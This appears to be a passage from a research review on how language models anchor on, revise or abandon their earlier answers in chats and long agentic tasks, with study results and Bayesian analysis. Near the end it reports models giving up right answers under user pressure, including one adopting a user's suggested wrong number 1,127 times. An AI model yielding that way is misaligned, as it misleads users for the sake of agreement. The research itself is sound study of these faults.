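The study's scores suggest that earlier work can also help. All four models, which had 3 to 7 billion parameters, scored 3 to 12 points higher on arithmetic when the user corrected facts than when the user added them. When the user corrects a fact, the model already has a full solution with a wrong number in it. That solution likely helped because its method was sound and the model only had to redo the sums.

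### Removing or summarising the earlier answers

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, edited the model's side of 350 real conversations from two public collections. They tested Qwen3-4B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.2 with five versions of the context:

- the full conversation;
- all the user's messages, with a placeholder for each earlier answer;
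- all the user's messages, with a one-sentence summary of each earlier answer;
- only the latest exchange and the new message;
- only the new message.

GPT-5 then compared each reply with the one the model gave when it had the full conversation. With either summaries or only the latest exchange, the replies were roughly as good or better for three of the four models. With placeholders, this was true for only one model, and with no history, it was true for none.

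Other models had written most of these earlier answers, which came from the logs. When the researchers repeated the test using each model's own earlier answers, the DeepSeek model and GPT-OSS-20B did better with those answers left out of the context, while Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 gave lower-quality replies.

The researchers also looked for "context pollution", where something from an earlier answer carries over into a later one and makes it worse. In one conversation, the user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for plotting complex data in two dimensions, and later wrote "use t-SNE instead", naming another such method. When the UMAP code was still in the context, the model copied a distance setting from it that didn't belong in the new program, but it wrote the program correctly without the old code.

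Claude Haiku 4.5 classified 729 of GPT-5.2's replies and found pollution in 104 (14.3%), spread across 59 of the 150 conversations. In the most common type, with 39 cases, GPT-5.2 stuck to an earlier task or assumption despite a new instruction. It reused unsuitable code in 30 cases and repeated an invented fact in 27.

A long context can degrade a model's answers whatever it contains. To rule out length as the cause, Jenny Huang and colleagues took the cases of these three types and replaced the earlier answers with unrelated text of the same length. The pollution disappeared every time. This shows that length wasn't the cause, but the result was close to guaranteed, since a model can't reuse code that is no longer in its context. The researchers also reran only the replies already classified as polluted. Some of those would have come out clean in a rerun with the original history, and some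 of the 625 clean replies might have got worse without the earlier answers.

How much removing earlier answers hurts a model's replies depends on what the user says next. GPT-5 classified 36.4% of later user messages as new requests that made sense by themselves, and replies to these were about as good without the earlier answers. The rest were follow-ups, and on those, GPT-5.2's replies without its earlier answers won only about 30% of the comparisons. For example, one user had asked for references and then wrote "The second one is not working", which makes no sense without the list.

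In *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026), discarding the model's turns is ideal by design when the user's messages contain the whole task, but success falls to 0% when the messages refer back to the model's output. With split questions, the user's messages always contain the whole task, so these questions show the best case for discarding turns. Requests for revision often refer back to the model's output. To act on "fix the third line", for example, the model needs the program in its context.

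### Replaying conversations without the model's answers

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, came closest to the test described at the start. They ran split conversations with GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B. Then they replayed the recorded user messages with every earlier answer replaced by the word "Acknowledged" and had the same model write a new final answer.

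Removing the models' earlier answers raised the average score over 2,973 conversations from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. Splitting up the task had lowered the five models' scores by about 0.186 on average, so removal recovered only about a seventh of the loss. We would expect it to recover far more if those answers caused 70% to 90% of the failures. The studies used different models and tasks, so the figures don't directly contradict each other. Replaying may also understate the benefit of removal, because a recorded message can be a reply to a question the model had asked and make less sense without it.

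The average effect was small, but there were large effects in both directions. On the tasks with right or wrong answers, the edit turned 303 of 595 failures into successes (50.9%) and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures (14.7%). Scores rose by 0.223 for function calls but fell by 0.133 for code, presumably because an earlier draft is useful when writing code. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.149 lower without its earlier answers, while the other four models scored higher.

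Li and colleagues controlled for length by repeating "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original. On 264 conversations, the gain was 0.068 with the long replacements and 0.069 with the short ones. This is a stronger control than the filler test on GPT-5.2 because it included conversations that had gone well and measured the final answer's score.

They also took 237 conversations in which splitting the task had lowered the score, replaced one answer at a time, and let the model rewrite everything after it. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one replacement helped. But each conversation got about six replacements, so one could have helped by chance, as with pass@k. Of the individual replacements, 31.5% helped, 10.8% hurt and the rest made no difference. The researchers reran 60 of the replacements with the largest effects twice, and only 43 had an effect in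 the same direction all three times, even though the models were set to choose the most probable token.

Replacing an answer was almost equally likely to help whether it came early or late in the conversation, so the most recent answers are not the only ones that hold a model back.

### Inserting wrong answers

Experimenters can also insert the wrong answers themselves. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) built conversations in which the user asks a question, the assistant's turn contains a wrong answer, and the user asks the same question again without comment. They repeated the wrong answer up to ten times and compared the model's next answer with its answer to the question alone.

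The accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 37% on average on 43 spatial reasoning problems. On programming problems, it fell by 36% after five wrong programs. Each model was tested on 50 programming problems it had already failed once, so the 36% figure applies to hard problems and can't be used to rank the models.

The researchers tested three small open models on six sets of multiple-choice questions and found that repetition lowered accuracy further. Averaged over the six sets, inserting one wrong answer lowered accuracy by 10% to 42%, depending on the model, and inserting five lowered it by 24% to 62%. A model's accuracy on a question without the inserted answers was only weakly correlated with its accuracy after them.

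When the models answered wrongly, they were mostly copying the inserted answer. GPQA-Diamond is a set of very hard science questions with four options each, so a model choosing at random among the three wrong options would match the inserted one a third of the time. Across seven small models, 45% to 87% of wrong answers matched it after two insertions, and 75% to 99% did after ten.

Nam and colleagues also measured how varied the answers were. They asked each of 50 questions 50 times and calculated the entropy of the answers,

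$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of attempts that chose option $i$. Entropy is 2 when a model chooses all four options equally often and 0 when it always chooses the same one. These are the averages:

| Model | No inserted answer | 2 inserted | 5 inserted | 10 inserted | User suggests an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.892 | 0.645 | 0.141 | 0.003 | 0.903 |
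| Gemma 2 9B | 0.864 | 0.457 | 0.196 | 0 | 0.384 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.642 | 0.178 | 0.069 | 0.017 | 0.032 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.582 | 0.093 | 0.018 | 0.033 | 0.321 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.302 | 0.756 | 0.377 | 0.152 | 0.966 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.159 | 0.997 | 0.680 | 0.479 | 0.635 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.783 | 0.149 | 0.072 | 0.017 | 0.306 |

If a model divides its answers to a question between two options, an entropy of 0.1 means that it chose the same option in about 99 of 100 attempts. Three of the seven models had an entropy of 0.18 or less after only two insertions. Asking such a model again is nearly useless if the inserted answer was wrong.

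Entropy also fell when the inserted answers were right. Low entropy isn't a fault in itself, but right answers can narrow a model's output in ways that matter. For five programming problems, the researchers inserted correct solutions that used an unusual method, such as a lookup table listing every possible input. Without the inserted solutions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 13, 3, 27, 45 and 8 different programs in 50 attempts at each problem. After five copies of the solution, it wrote 1, 1, 1, 4 and 16.

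An evaluator who sees a model repeat itself in a conversation can't conclude that training has sharpened it. Sharpening narrows a model's answers by changing its parameters, but in the entropy results the parameters stayed the same and the narrowing came entirely from the context. To check for sharpening, the evaluator also has to measure how much the model's answers vary when its earlier answers are not in the context.

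### Loyalty to its own answers or deference to the context

Many of the answers that *Pigeonholing* inserted were not the model's own. For programming, it inserted the model's most common mistake. For spatial problems that a model always solved, it inserted a random whole number between 0 and 100, and for multiple-choice questions, a random wrong option. Models copied even the random answers, so they were giving weight to an answer because it was in the context. This is one form of anchoring on own output as defined at the start, but it is not evidence that a model favors answers it wrote itself.

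In the same experiments, wrong answers suggested by the user lowered accuracy by 39% on the spatial problems and 45% on the programming problems, slightly more than wrong answers in the assistant's turns did. If models relied mainly on their own earlier answers, the assistant's errors should have lowered accuracy more. The comparison is imperfect, because the user's suggestion appeared once, with the words "I think the correct answer is", while the assistant's wrong programs appeared five times. On controversial questions, however, models switched sides more often when the opposite view appeared in the assistant's turn (28% of responses) than when the user held it (18%).

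A model may treat text as its own simply because it appears in the assistant's turn. When Jenny Huang and colleagues filled GPT-5.2's turns with unrelated text, one of its replies apologised for the "unrelated garbage text" in "my earlier replies". To test whether a model sticks to an answer because it wrote it, an experimenter would have to put two equally wrong answers in the assistant's turn, one written by the model and one by another model, and compare how readily the model abandons each.

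The two versions of the Huang experiment come close to testing this. The DeepSeek model and GPT-OSS-20B benefited from the answers in the logs but did worse with their own. Attachment to their own answers could explain this, but a simpler explanation is that stronger models wrote the answers in the logs, so those answers were more useful. We can't tell which explanation is right without matching the answers for quality.

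A model can also keep using a rejected idea that never appeared in its own answers. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 414 tasks, with and without a change that the user proposes and then rejects. For example, the user considers buying 2 bags instead of 4, then decides to keep the 4. When the whole task was in one message, adding a rejected proposal lowered average accuracy from 91.7% to 84.2%. The models had given no earlier answers in that setting, so their own answers can't explain the drop. When the task was split across a conversation, the rejected proposal lowered accuracy from 55.4% to 47.4% and appeared in about 60% of the new errors.

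This matters for anyone trying to fix a model that repeats its mistakes. If the problem were loyalty to its own answers, it might be enough to present them as someone else's. The evidence points more towards a general difficulty in discarding material that no longer applies, whoever wrote it. (Holding on to an earlier answer can also be the right thing to do, which none of these tests was designed to judge.)

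### How newer models do

Tests of newer models differ greatly in how much splitting a conversation lowers scores. Junle Chen and colleagues found an average loss of 36.3 percentage points across eight models. In the replay study, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 0.137 on the scale from 0 to 1, the smallest loss of the five models. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested the same model on questions that required looking up documents and found an average loss of 5.4 points in F1, which measures an answer's overlap with a reference answer. GPT-5.6 Luna scored highest in that study both with and without splitting.

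The type of task explains much of the spread. In Junle Chen and colleagues' test, splitting the task lowered accuracy as follows:

| Model | Code: one message | Code: split | Database queries: one message | Database queries: split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96% | 93% | 94% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98% | 95% | 93% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97% | 88% | 94% | 42% |

The researchers suggest that recent work on conversational coding has made models more robust there. If so, training can reduce the weakness, at least in one domain. The database figures call for some caution because five of the eight models scored between 42% and 43% on the split database tasks, although they differed a lot in size and ability. Such close agreement looks more like a limit built into the test than a weakness that the five models happen to share equally.

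Of these newer tests, only the replay study edited the model's earlier answers, so only its results can show that those answers caused part of the loss. Without their earlier answers, GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5 both did better on average, but performance on code tasks as a whole got worse. To test whether a particular model is held by its own earlier answers, an evaluator has to make the same edit on the kind of task the model will be used for, and should also replay some conversations unedited to see how much scores vary by chance.

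## A model's own errors in long agentic tasks

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, for example by running a command, reading the result and choosing the next command. In a chat, the user may spot a wrong answer, but an agent can work for hundreds of steps with nobody watching. Its mistakes stay in its context, and later steps build on them. Revision here means noticing an error partway through a task and fixing it, sometimes with a hint from a failed test or an error message and sometimes without one.

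### Step accuracy and repair

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, whatever happened before, and a single error ruins the task. Its chance of completing $H$ steps is $p^H$. Setting this equal to one half gives the length at which the agent has even odds of success:

$$p^H = \tfrac{1}{2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

With 99% accuracy per step, $H$ is 0.6931 / 0.01005, or about 69 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that small gains in step accuracy can let a model complete much longer tasks.

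Now suppose the agent repairs a share $r$ of its errors before the next step. A step ruins the task only if the agent makes an error and fails to repair it, which has probability $(1-p)(1-r)$. If it repairs nine errors in ten, that is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, and

$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.999} \approx 693$$

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time on its first try and repairs nine in ten of its errors. It can then complete tasks about ten times longer than it could without repair. Raising its first-try accuracy to 99.9% would have the same effect, so the length of the tasks an agent completes doesn't show how well it revises.

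The calculation also assumes that the agent never spoils a step that was right. If it checks every step and has a breakage rate $b$, the chance that a step ends up right is $p(1-b) + (1-p)r$. With a breakage rate of 1%, this chance is 0.9891, and the agent reaches even odds at about 63 steps, sooner than it would without checking. Because right steps outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1, checking helps only if it spoils fewer than about 0.9% of the right steps.

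Many errors in real tasks do no lasting harm, so a model can still succeed after making them. But its accuracy on each step may fall once there are errors in the context.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a list of five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the user gives one word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total and writes only the new total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the model should write 88 and then 57.

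They ran the task on Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of having made no errors. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

The measure of single-turn accuracy counts each error only once. If the model writes 58 instead of 57 and the next word is worth −64, then −6 counts as correct because 58 − 64 = −6. Accuracy still fell as the conversation went on, so the models were making new errors more often, not just carrying old ones forward.

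The drop in accuracy could have been caused by the growing length of the context or by the errors in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier totals with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If accuracy is lower at turn 100 than at turn 1 even after a history with no errors, the length of the context is a cause. Any further drop as the share of errors rises is due to the errors, because the number of turns stays the same.

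Both length and errors in the history lowered accuracy. The effect of length shrank as models got bigger, and the three largest models tested this way (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, all with over 200 billion parameters) were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. But their accuracy fell steadily as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because models learn to continue a text in the most likely way. A text full of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total, and larger models are, if anything, better at picking up such patterns.

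This is stronger evidence than most of the chat experiments provide, because the researchers varied only the amount of error, but it is limited to adding numbers. They also read annotated failures from three sets of more realistic agent tasks, looking for runs in which the agent kept repeating or building on its mistakes. They estimated that about 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions that need tools), 33% on WebShop (simulated shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) resembled self-conditioning. These estimates are much weaker evidence, because nobody tested whether the agent would have succeeded with the errors edited out.

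### What a reasoning trace changes

The models in these tests wrote their totals without reasoning through the steps first. When the researchers turned on the Qwen3 models' reasoning traces, self-conditioning disappeared. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same no matter how many of the earlier totals were wrong, even when all of them were.

This counts against a simple claim that training with outcome rewards harms revision. Qwen's developers used reinforcement learning to train these models to reason before they answer. If that kind of training generally made models more susceptible to their own errors, these models should have been badly affected, but they weren't affected at all. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may be what protects them, because it rewards success at the task instead of a likely continuation of the text.

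Their other explanation has less to do with training. The software removed the reasoning from earlier turns before each new turn, and the researchers found no references to earlier answers in the new traces. If this explanation is right, the models avoided their old errors by working out each turn independently rather than by finding and correcting them, so the result is weak evidence about their ability to repair errors.

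The Qwen3 models also showed self-conditioning when their reasoning traces were switched off, so reinforcement learning alone isn't enough to prevent it in a model that answers directly. The study didn't include versions of the models from before reinforcement learning, so it can't show whether the training helped. It does show that a model with this training can avoid self-conditioning when it is allowed to reason.

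Prompting a model to reason is not enough either, since Gemma 3 models prompted to reason step by step still did worse as the share of errors rose. However, their histories had to include the reasoning from earlier turns, because the models stopped reasoning without it. They therefore differed from the Qwen3 models both in training and in what their histories contained.

Telling models to check the previous total before adding to it helped the Gemma 3 models in the early turns, but the extra text filled their context sooner and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 models with reasoning traces barely improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking. Showing a model only its most recent turns worked better, but this is possible only when the task doesn't depend on earlier turns.

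Majority voting beat revision in Mirzaei's comparisons on mathematics problems, but here it helped Gemma 3 12B only slightly. The model gained far more from step-by-step reasoning than from voting on each turn, even when voting used as many tokens. Fresh attempts may therefore be a weaker alternative to revision when a task consists of many dependent steps.

### Tasks in which some parts fail and others don't

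A single accuracy figure per step can hide which part of the step goes wrong. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) scored three parts of each step separately. Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning trace off, processed a ledger of 400 records, each with a code and two numbers. For each record, it had to write a running count of the records, copy the code and add the two numbers. If the code had already appeared, it had to report a duplicate instead of the sum. The model's answers, including its errors, stayed in its context.

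The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps over 20 runs. Its error rate for copying and adding stayed between 0.37% and 0.49%. Only its recognition of duplicates clearly got worse. Up to and including the first such error in each run, the rate was 0.19% per step before step 200 and 1.1% afterward. A repeat on a second machine gave nearly the same result.

Much of the increase came from the task getting harder. A code can't reappear after a gap of 300 steps until 300 steps have passed, so the longest gaps occur only late in a run. When a code reappeared after 5 or 40 steps, the model missed it about as often late in the run (4 times in 100) as early on (7 in 120). Most of the late errors were either duplicates missed after long gaps or false alarms, in which the model mistook a new code for an old one. False alarms rose from 1 in 3,860 new codes before step 200 to 39 in 3,740 after it.

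Serval also looked at only the steps that came before the first error of any kind. The duplicate error rate still rose, from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385. Five errors are too few to measure the increase well, but self-conditioning can't explain errors that occur when the history contains none. So when a model does worse late in a long task, its earlier mistakes are not necessarily the cause. To find out whether they are, an evaluator has to control the errors in the history, as Sinha and colleagues did, and check that the late steps are no harder than the early ones.

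The counter turned out to be less robust than its perfect record suggested. In a follow-up, Serval changed one of the model's own lines so that its count was ten too high. In all 20 runs, the count was still ten too high 16 to 20 steps later. The model had never made a counting error, and it never repaired this one. Nothing in the context marked the number as wrong, and adding one to the last number is a sensible way to count, but the result shows how far accuracy and repair can come apart. (By Sinha and colleagues' measure, every step after the change would count as correct, because the model kept adding one.)

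When a message before each record gave the true count, the model was counting correctly again within two steps in all 20 runs. A single reminder was less reliable. In another experiment, irrelevant text before each record caused counting errors in 15 of 20 runs, and the model was told the true count once, after its first error. In five of those 15 runs, the count was never right again. In eight, it was right for at least five steps, but in four of those eight it later went wrong again. The model could use the correct number, but it often followed its own earlier numbers once the reminder stopped.

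These results all come from one small model working without a reasoning trace. Larger Qwen3 models were much better at recognising duplicates. From step 173 on, the 8-billion-parameter model made at least one duplicate error in every run, while the 32-billion-parameter model made none in 18 of 20 runs.

### From one task to the next

Agents increasingly keep records of earlier tasks and read them before starting new ones, so an error in one task can affect later ones. Zhang and Lin (2026), in *After the Fix*, took tasks that an agent had failed and had a simulated user give feedback until the agent got them right. They then gave the agent a related task with the record of the earlier one in its context, ending either at the failure or after the correction. They also ran each new task with no record.

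They did this with 100 pairs of tasks in ThinkingBox, a simulated business environment with insurance and consulting work, and the same number in APEX, which covers banking, law and consulting. In one version of APEX the agent also inherited the files from the earlier task, and in the other it got only text. These are the numbers of new tasks, out of 100, in which the agent succeeded:

| Environment | No record | Failed attempt | Corrected attempt |
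|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkingBox | 42 | 23 | 67 |
| APEX, with files | 44 | 42 | 41 |
| APEX, text only | 47 | 45 | 45 |

In ThinkingBox, agents did worse on new tasks after reading a failed attempt than with no record, and much better after reading a corrected one. Many of the tasks required the agent to open a ticket, do the work and then close the ticket, and much of the difference came from whether agents followed this procedure. They broke it in 55 of the new tasks after reading a failed attempt and in 2 after reading a corrected one. The feedback behind the corrections contained information that also applied to the next task, so the result is about revision after feedback and doesn't show that agents can find such errors unaided.

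The difference between 23 and 67 is also larger than the benefit of having a corrected record. With the corrected record, the agent succeeded in 46 tasks it had failed with the uncorrected one, but it had already succeeded in 22 of those with no record. In those 22, the correction only undid the harm of reading about the failure.

There was no such overall effect on APEX. In the text-only version, correcting the record turned ten failures into successes and ten successes into failures. In one task, the user asked for a valuation that assumed cash arrives in the middle of each year, but the corrected record described end-of-year discounting as approved by the user. The agent calculated both and chose the end-of-year figure, which was wrong for the new task. It had got the task right when given no record and when given the failed attempt.

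Zhang and Lin ran each condition only once per task, and the ThinkingBox tasks fall into just 15 related groups, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the contrast between the two environments makes sense, because a corrected attempt helps when the next task follows the same rules and can mislead the model when the rules have changed.

An agent that keeps no record may repeat a failure it has already corrected. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026) tested an agent built on Qwen3.6-27B on 185 tasks it had previously failed. The agent attempted each task on three separate occasions, with up to two tries each time. It solved 42 tasks on the first occasion. Of those, it solved 22 again on the second (52.4%) and only 18 on all three (42.9%).

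So more than half of the apparent corrections didn't last. The agent's parameters hadn't changed and it remembered nothing, which means many of the 42 successes were lucky retries. They weren't all luck, though, because if every task had a 23% chance of success on each attempt, the agent would have solved only about 10 of the 42 again.

The researchers also tested a version that turns each failure into a written lesson and trains a small set of extra parameters on it. The agent loads these parameters when it gets the same task again. This version solved 52 tasks on the first occasion, 40 of them again on the second (76.9%) and 35 on all three (67.3%). The two versions' percentages cover different sets of corrected tasks, but the agent also did better with the stored lessons across all 185 tasks, solving 18.9% on all three occasions compared with 9.7% without them. An evaluator who counts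 a single successful retry as a repair will therefore overestimate how much an agent has learned from its mistake.

### Long tasks that models complete

Agents complete many long tasks, which they could rarely do if their errors always piled up. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it is predicted to succeed half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour.

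The 27 hours are a person's working time, and a model may need much less, but they give some idea of the number of steps. If each step took a person one minute, the task would have 1,620 steps. An agent with 99% accuracy per step and no ability to repair errors would complete it about once in 12 million attempts. To succeed half the time, an agent could leave at most about one fatal error unrepaired per 2,300 steps.

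Models could reach that level by making fewer errors or by repairing more of them, and a time horizon doesn't measure the two separately. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the METR paper that introduced the measure, attributed the growth in time horizons mainly to "greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes", along with better reasoning and tool use. That explanation was for earlier models, the best of which had a time horizon of under two hours.

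These results make it hard to argue that current training leaves agents unable to recover from their errors. They come from strong models, whereas the experiments that isolated self-conditioning used weaker ones, mostly without reasoning traces. But METR's tasks are mostly in software, where an agent can run its program and see it fail. An agent drafting a legal argument gets no such feedback, so a long time horizon on software tasks is weak evidence that it would notice its mistakes in legal work.

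## When a model should keep its answer and when it should change it

If a model's answer was probably right and an objection to it was weak, the model should repeat the answer, so repetition alone doesn't show that the model can't revise. To judge a revision, an evaluator needs a standard for how far a given piece of evidence should move an answer. Here, the evidence is advice or an objection from someone else, and some objections carry almost no information.

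### How far advice should move an answer

Suppose a model is 80% confident in its answer to a question with two options, and answers it gives with that confidence are right 80% of the time. An adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other option. Either the model is right and the adviser wrong, which has probability 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, or the adviser is right and the model wrong, which has probability 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. Bayes' rule compares the two:

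$$P(\text{model right} \mid \text{adviser disagrees}) = \frac{0.24}{0.24 + 0.14} \approx 63\%$$

The model should become less confident but keep its answer. With confidence $c$ and adviser accuracy $q$, the result is

$$\frac{c(1-q)}{c(1-q) + (1-c)q}$$

which falls below one half exactly when $q$ is greater than $c$. So the model should switch only if the adviser is more reliable than the model is confident. If the adviser had agreed, the model's confidence should have risen to about 90%. An adviser who is right half the time is no better than a coin and should leave it at 80%.

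The 63% figure assumes that the model and the adviser make mistakes independently. Two models trained on similar text often make the same mistakes. This changes the figure but not the decision, because however much their mistakes overlap, the chance that only the model is right exceeds the chance that only the adviser is right by 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1.

The same arithmetic applies to "Are you sure?", unless the user asks it after every answer. If the user is twice as likely to ask it after a wrong answer, 80% should fall to 67%. To justify a switch, the user would have to be more than four times as likely to ask it after a wrong answer. (The question can still be useful if it prompts the model to check its work and find a mistake.)

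A model usually shouldn't become more confident when it sees its own earlier answer, because that answer came from the same question and the same knowledge. Reasoning models are an exception when software removes their reasoning trace between turns. The earlier answer may then be all that remains of a long calculation, and it deserves more weight than a quick second guess.

### Two departures from the standard

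Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues compared models with this standard in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025). In their main experiment, Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 questions about the latitudes of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak is at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. It answered with only a letter, with no written reasoning. The researchers measured its confidence using the probabilities it gave the two letters, rescaled to match its accuracy more closely.

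In the second step, the model saw the question again, with its first answer either visible or replaced by "xx". The prompt said that another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, had also answered. That answer agreed with the first one, disagreed with it or was hidden. This other model didn't exist, so the researchers could set its answer and accuracy freely. They ran every question under all 36 combinations of these conditions.

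The table shows how far the model's final confidence in its first answer was above or below the Bayesian value, in percentage points:

| Adviser's answer | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Masked | +0.1 | +21.0 |
| Agrees | +5.1 | +9.0 |
| Disagrees | −30.0 | +8.6 |

With both answers masked, the model's confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy. When its own answer was visible, the model became much too confident, even though that answer added no new information, and it changed the answer only when the adviser disagreed.

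The model also gave too much weight to disagreement. When its first answer was hidden, opposing advice lowered its confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have, while supporting advice had close to the right effect. In the example above, a drop that size would take the model's confidence from 80% to about 37%, and it would wrongly switch answers.

The model's switching points show the same fault. With its first answer hidden, it switched more than half the time whenever its confidence was below these levels:

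| Adviser's accuracy | Should switch below | Usually switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The first row is the most striking, because advice no better than a coin flip should never change an answer. The gaps here are much larger than the average difference between the model's confidence and its accuracy, which was about 9 points even after rescaling.

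When the model could see its answer and the adviser disagreed, the two faults partly offset each other. The model switched in 39.2% of cases, compared with 85.0% when its answer was hidden, and its confidence was only 8.6 points too high. An evaluator who tested only this condition, the one closest to ordinary conversation, would find a slightly overconfident model and miss both large faults. After correcting for the boost from seeing the first answer, Kumaran and colleagues found that the model still gave opposing advice about twice the weight it deserved.

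GPT-4o showed both faults. OpenAI's o1-preview also changed its answers less often when it could see them, but the researchers couldn't measure its confidence because they had no access to its probabilities. All these models are now old, and a forced choice between two letters doesn't let a model reconsider.

### Copying, context and ownership

A model could appear overconfident just because it copied the answer letter in its context without rereading the question. To test this, the researchers had Gemma pick the even number from a pair, then replaced its right answers with wrong ones. Gemma changed 74.5% of the wrong answers but only 8.8% of the right ones, so it was still reading the question. But it kept about a quarter of the wrong answers on a task it could do perfectly, so copying may explain part of the effect.

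Even when the relevant facts were in the context, the model changed its answer less often when its first answer was visible (17.2%) than when it was hidden (33.2%). For this test, the researchers invented cities and listed 400 of their latitudes in the prompt. They were checking another possible explanation for the effect, that models rely more on text in the context than on knowledge stored in their parameters.

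The last control labeled the visible answer as coming from another language model of similar size. The effect disappeared, and the model changed its answer in 33.2% of cases when that answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. This is the reverse of what follows from Bayes' rule, because a second model's agreement is evidence, unlike a reminder of one's own answer.

This is better evidence that models favor their own answers than the inserted-error experiments, because the researchers changed who was said to have given the answer. It is compatible with those experiments, in which models also followed random answers and users' suggestions, because a model can give too much weight to anything in its context and extra weight to answers presented as its own. For two-option factual questions, presenting an earlier answer as someone else's may be a simple way to reduce anchoring.

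### Models that rarely change and models that change too readily

Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, questioned five models about their answers to arithmetic word problems. They sent one of three follow-ups after every answer, right or wrong: "Are you sure?", the same question naming the model's answer, or "Shouldn't it be 36?", where 36 was never the right answer. These are the results for four of the models on the 2,511 problems that had an answer, with ranges across the three follow-ups:

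| Model | Right at first | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 99.2–99.5% | About 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 97% | 97.0–99.7% | About 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 98.0–98.3% | 11.8–23.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 70B | 95% | 56.6–69.1% | 62–70% |

GPT-4o kept about 72% of its wrong answers and replaced most of the others with new wrong ones. The DeepSeek model corrected most of its wrong answers, but it also abandoned 30% to 40% of its right ones.

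GPT-4o's 72% rests on only about 75 wrong answers, and its behaviour is less stubborn than it sounds. It changed more than a quarter of its wrong answers and under 1% of its right ones, so it was far more willing to change when it should. With 97% of its answers right and a follow-up that carried no information, keeping nearly all of them was sensible. DeepSeek's willingness to change cost far more than it gained, because it had so many more right answers to lose. Its rates imply that questioning lowered its accuracy from 95% to about 62%. (The study's appendix gives 37%, which doesn't fit the rates.)

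The researchers also used 2,600 problems that lacked the information needed to solve them, where the right response was to say so. On these problems, the DeepSeek model was right 18% of the time at first and 54% after the follow-up. It still abandoned 12% to 31% of its right responses, but its accuracy rose because most of its first responses were wrong and it corrected many of them.

As with repeated review, questioning raises accuracy only if first-answer accuracy is below $r/(r+b)$. For the DeepSeek model, this threshold is roughly 63% on the solvable problems, where its first-answer accuracy was higher, and 68% on the unsolvable ones, where it was lower. Questioning therefore had to reduce accuracy on the solvable problems and raise it on the unsolvable ones.

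Stubbornness and yielding are therefore separate faults, and a single revision score hides both. Suppose two models each get 80% of their first answers right. When questioned, one corrects 10% of its wrong answers but changes 2.5% of its right answers to wrong ones. The other corrects 60% and spoils 15%. Accuracy stays at 80% for both, but the first model changes only about 4% of its answers, while the second changes about 24%.

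A model can also keep its answers in one setting and accept a user's suggestion in another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 98% of its right answers on solvable problems, but when the user suggested 36 for an unsolvable problem, it gave that answer 1,127 times.

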